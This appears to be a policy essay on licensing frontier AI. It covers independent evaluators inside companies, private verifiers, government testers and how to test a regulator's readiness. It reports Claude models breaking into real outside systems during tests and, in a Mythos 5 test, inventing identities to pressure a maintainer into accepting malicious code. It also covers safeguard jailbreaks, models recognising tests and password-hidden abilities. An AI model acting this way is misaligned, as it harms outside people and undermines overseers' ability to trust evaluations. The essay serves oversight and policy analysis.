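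Evaluators who work inside a company can see more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six researchers got company laptops, desks and internal tools. Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

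This access has already been useful. While Anthropic was collecting records to share with METR in August, it found test transcripts that its own search had missed. They contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real outside system during a test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

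The first large study from inside Anthropic also showed how much the company can withhold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. For this study, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could tell the public about the cancellation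 but could not require Anthropic to allow the check.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. The complaint about ties has some basis, since METR works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team there, who declined, and METR disclosed the offer. But METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic in public. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

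A licensing statute could solve much of this problem immediately, because an agency can refuse an applicant that withholds evidence. But the statute would not cover a model like Model 2 if Congress required a license only for release.

### Paying private firms to check

The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers instead. These firms could charge developers enough to pay salaries that Congress would never fund, and competing firms might try different methods of testing. But a developer that chooses its own verifier can replace one that finds too many problems. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before 2008, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to another agency. Boeing's employees had a more direct conflict when they checked their own company's designs.

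An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported dirty plants as clean. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, had them paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

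Congress could require the same for AI verifiers, and the July bill already calls for rules on conflicts of interest. But a pollution inspector can check a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney, whereas experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. The government would therefore need some excellent testers of its own to tell a careful verifier from a lenient one. Using private verifiers would reduce the number of experts it had to hire, but it would still have to compete for the best ones.

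### What government testers have found

AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026 its team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. It has also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in much less time than the roughly 20 hours a skilled person would need. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer.

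These results are good evidence that government testers can find dangers, since one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. Showing that a model is safe is harder, because testers who fail to break a safeguard after a week may just have been unlucky or missed the right approach. If every leading model has major gaps in its safeguards, an agency would have to decide which gaps to tolerate or approve none of the models.

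A test of Mythos 5 shows how much a model's test results depend on the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. For instance, it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

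Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent. More runs would narrow that range, but only for this task, with the internet on and the safeguards off. They wouldn't show how often a customer's model would do the same. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, and it no longer routinely connects such tests to the internet.

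### What a drug trial has that a model evaluation lacks

A drug trial tests the same product that pharmacies will sell, but an AI developer can change a model's filters, instructions and tools after the test, as Anthropic did when it added a new filter to Fable 5 in June. Requiring a new license for every change would delay repairs to security flaws, while exempting changes would let a developer win approval for a tightly restricted version and then loosen the restrictions.

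A drug trial also tests a particular use. If a company proposes a label saying that its drug lowers blood pressure in adults, for example, it tests the drug on adults with high blood pressure. But people may use the same AI model to write software or get help with chemistry, and no sample of tasks covers everything they will try.

Finally, the best trials measure something patients care about, such as survival. With Makena, a substitute measure didn't predict the real benefit. Most model evaluations also rely on substitutes, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps start a pandemic. Testers measure whether a model can answer questions about viruses or break into a practice network. They don't yet have a record showing how much a model with a given score raises the chance of a real attack.

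Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell raised related doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes them as saying that approval works in a world of "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI does not fit. They also warn that regulators may set standards as if future harms could be no worse than past ones. But they see one advantage in licensing. Drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they have good reason to behave well toward the agency that will judge their next application, and AI companies replace their models even faster.

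Sample size has since become less of a problem, because testers can run a model thousands of times at little cost. If 30,000 runs produced no dangerous failure, that would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But this holds only if real requests resemble the test requests, since repeating one kind of test gives a precise estimate for that kind of request and little information about others. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean 100,000 dangerous failures if the model handles a billion requests.

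### A licensing process modeled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* proposes a process based on how the FAA certifies new aircraft. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Planning | The developer reports how much computing power it expects to use |
| Before training | The agency authorizes training after reviewing the developer's timeline, its forecast of the model's abilities, and its safety and security measures |
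| During training | The agency lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one |
| After training | The developer runs the experiments, and the agency verifies the results and sets conditions on use |
| After release | The agency inspects, and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval |

This design, like the development license suggested in 2023, would cover theft and internal use before release. Its author rated twelve obstacles and called five "deep", meaning that licensing would fail without much more work. The five include stopping developers from secretly using a model internally, writing a complete list of requirements, and finding experiments that show a model meets them.

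Writing the list of requirements is probably the hardest part of judging frontier models. FAA rules for large aircraft contain thousands of specific conditions, including that a flight attendant must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Officials know to require this because people understand how planes are flown and how flights go wrong. With AI, officials would have to anticipate many dangers that no one had yet experienced. Tests of AI models also go out of date. METR noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

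*Certified Safe* suggests that an agency may not need a precise estimate of risk. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial rocket launch to 0.0001, but nobody could calculate that number for an AI model. An agency could instead require developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That would be workable, but officials would have to decide whether safety measures were worth their cost without knowing how much they reduced the risk.

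### Models that can tell they are being tested

Volkswagen sold 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in ordinary driving. An AI developer could cheat similarly, since researchers have trained models to hide an ability until someone enters a password. But a model may also behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it.

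In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

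It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real systems for a simulation. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that the systems around them were real. A model may therefore behave better than usual because it treats the situation as a possible test, or more recklessly because it treats its actions as harmless.

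Drug researchers have a similar problem with patients who feel better because they know they are getting treatment, and they solve it by giving others an identical-looking placebo. AI testers would need tests that look just like real work, which they could build from records of real use with customers' details removed. This is another reason an agency would need access to a company's data.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

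In the clearest recent example of outside judgment, METR researchers on October 20 reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The researchers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions.

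Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

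A licensing official would find this evidence hard to use because it is inadequate to prove either safety or danger. If the developer has to prove safety, as drug companies do, the official should refuse the license. If the government has to prove danger, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the model stays in use. The burden of proof would therefore decide the case, and Congress can assign that burden without knowing anything about AI.

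The reassurance also may not last, because it rests on limits to what the models can do. METR had failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 in June, and its October review covered models as of July 15, more than three months earlier. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, had found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

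### Whether the science could come after the law

Optimists can point out that the FDA and the nuclear regulators received their powers before they had the science to use them well. Congress passed the 1938 drug law a decade before the first modern randomized trial. The 1962 law required "well-controlled investigations", but the FDA did not define the term in its regulations until 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed dozens of reactors before anyone could estimate a plant's overall risk. For drugs, the law helped create the science, because companies ran thousands of trials they would otherwise have had little reason to pay for.

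An AI agency could likewise make good evidence a condition of release. It could also require several layers of protection, as reactor regulators did. Even if its officials can't estimate the chance of a disaster, they can check whether a developer guards its models against theft, monitors the AI agents it uses internally and can shut a model off quickly.

An AI agency would have less time to build up knowledge than the older agencies had. A drug that the FDA studied in 1962 was the same chemical in 1970, so knowledge about it accumulated, whereas an AI agency would have to study a new model every few months. The older agencies also learned partly from failures that the country could survive. The elixir of 1937 killed about 100 people, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island caused few if any deaths. If the first serious AI failure is much worse than these, an agency could not safely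 rely on failures to learn how to judge models.

### How an agency could show it was ready

Legislators could test an agency before giving it the power to license. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its workings or training data, failed.

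Congress could order a larger version, in which outside researchers secretly plant dangerous flaws in some models and leave others clean. The agency would have to find the flaws without raising too many false alarms. The test could start with twenty flawed models, though an agency that catches only 86 percent of flaws would still find all of them about one time in 20. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

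The agency could also have two of its teams review the same models separately. If the teams often disagreed about approval, a developer's license would depend on which team reviewed its model. Before each release, the agency could publish a forecast, such as a 10 percent chance that outsiders will defeat the model's main safeguards within a month. After 50 releases, anyone could compare the forecasts with what happened. CAISI could begin this work now, without any power to block a model, but only if the administration let it publish the results.
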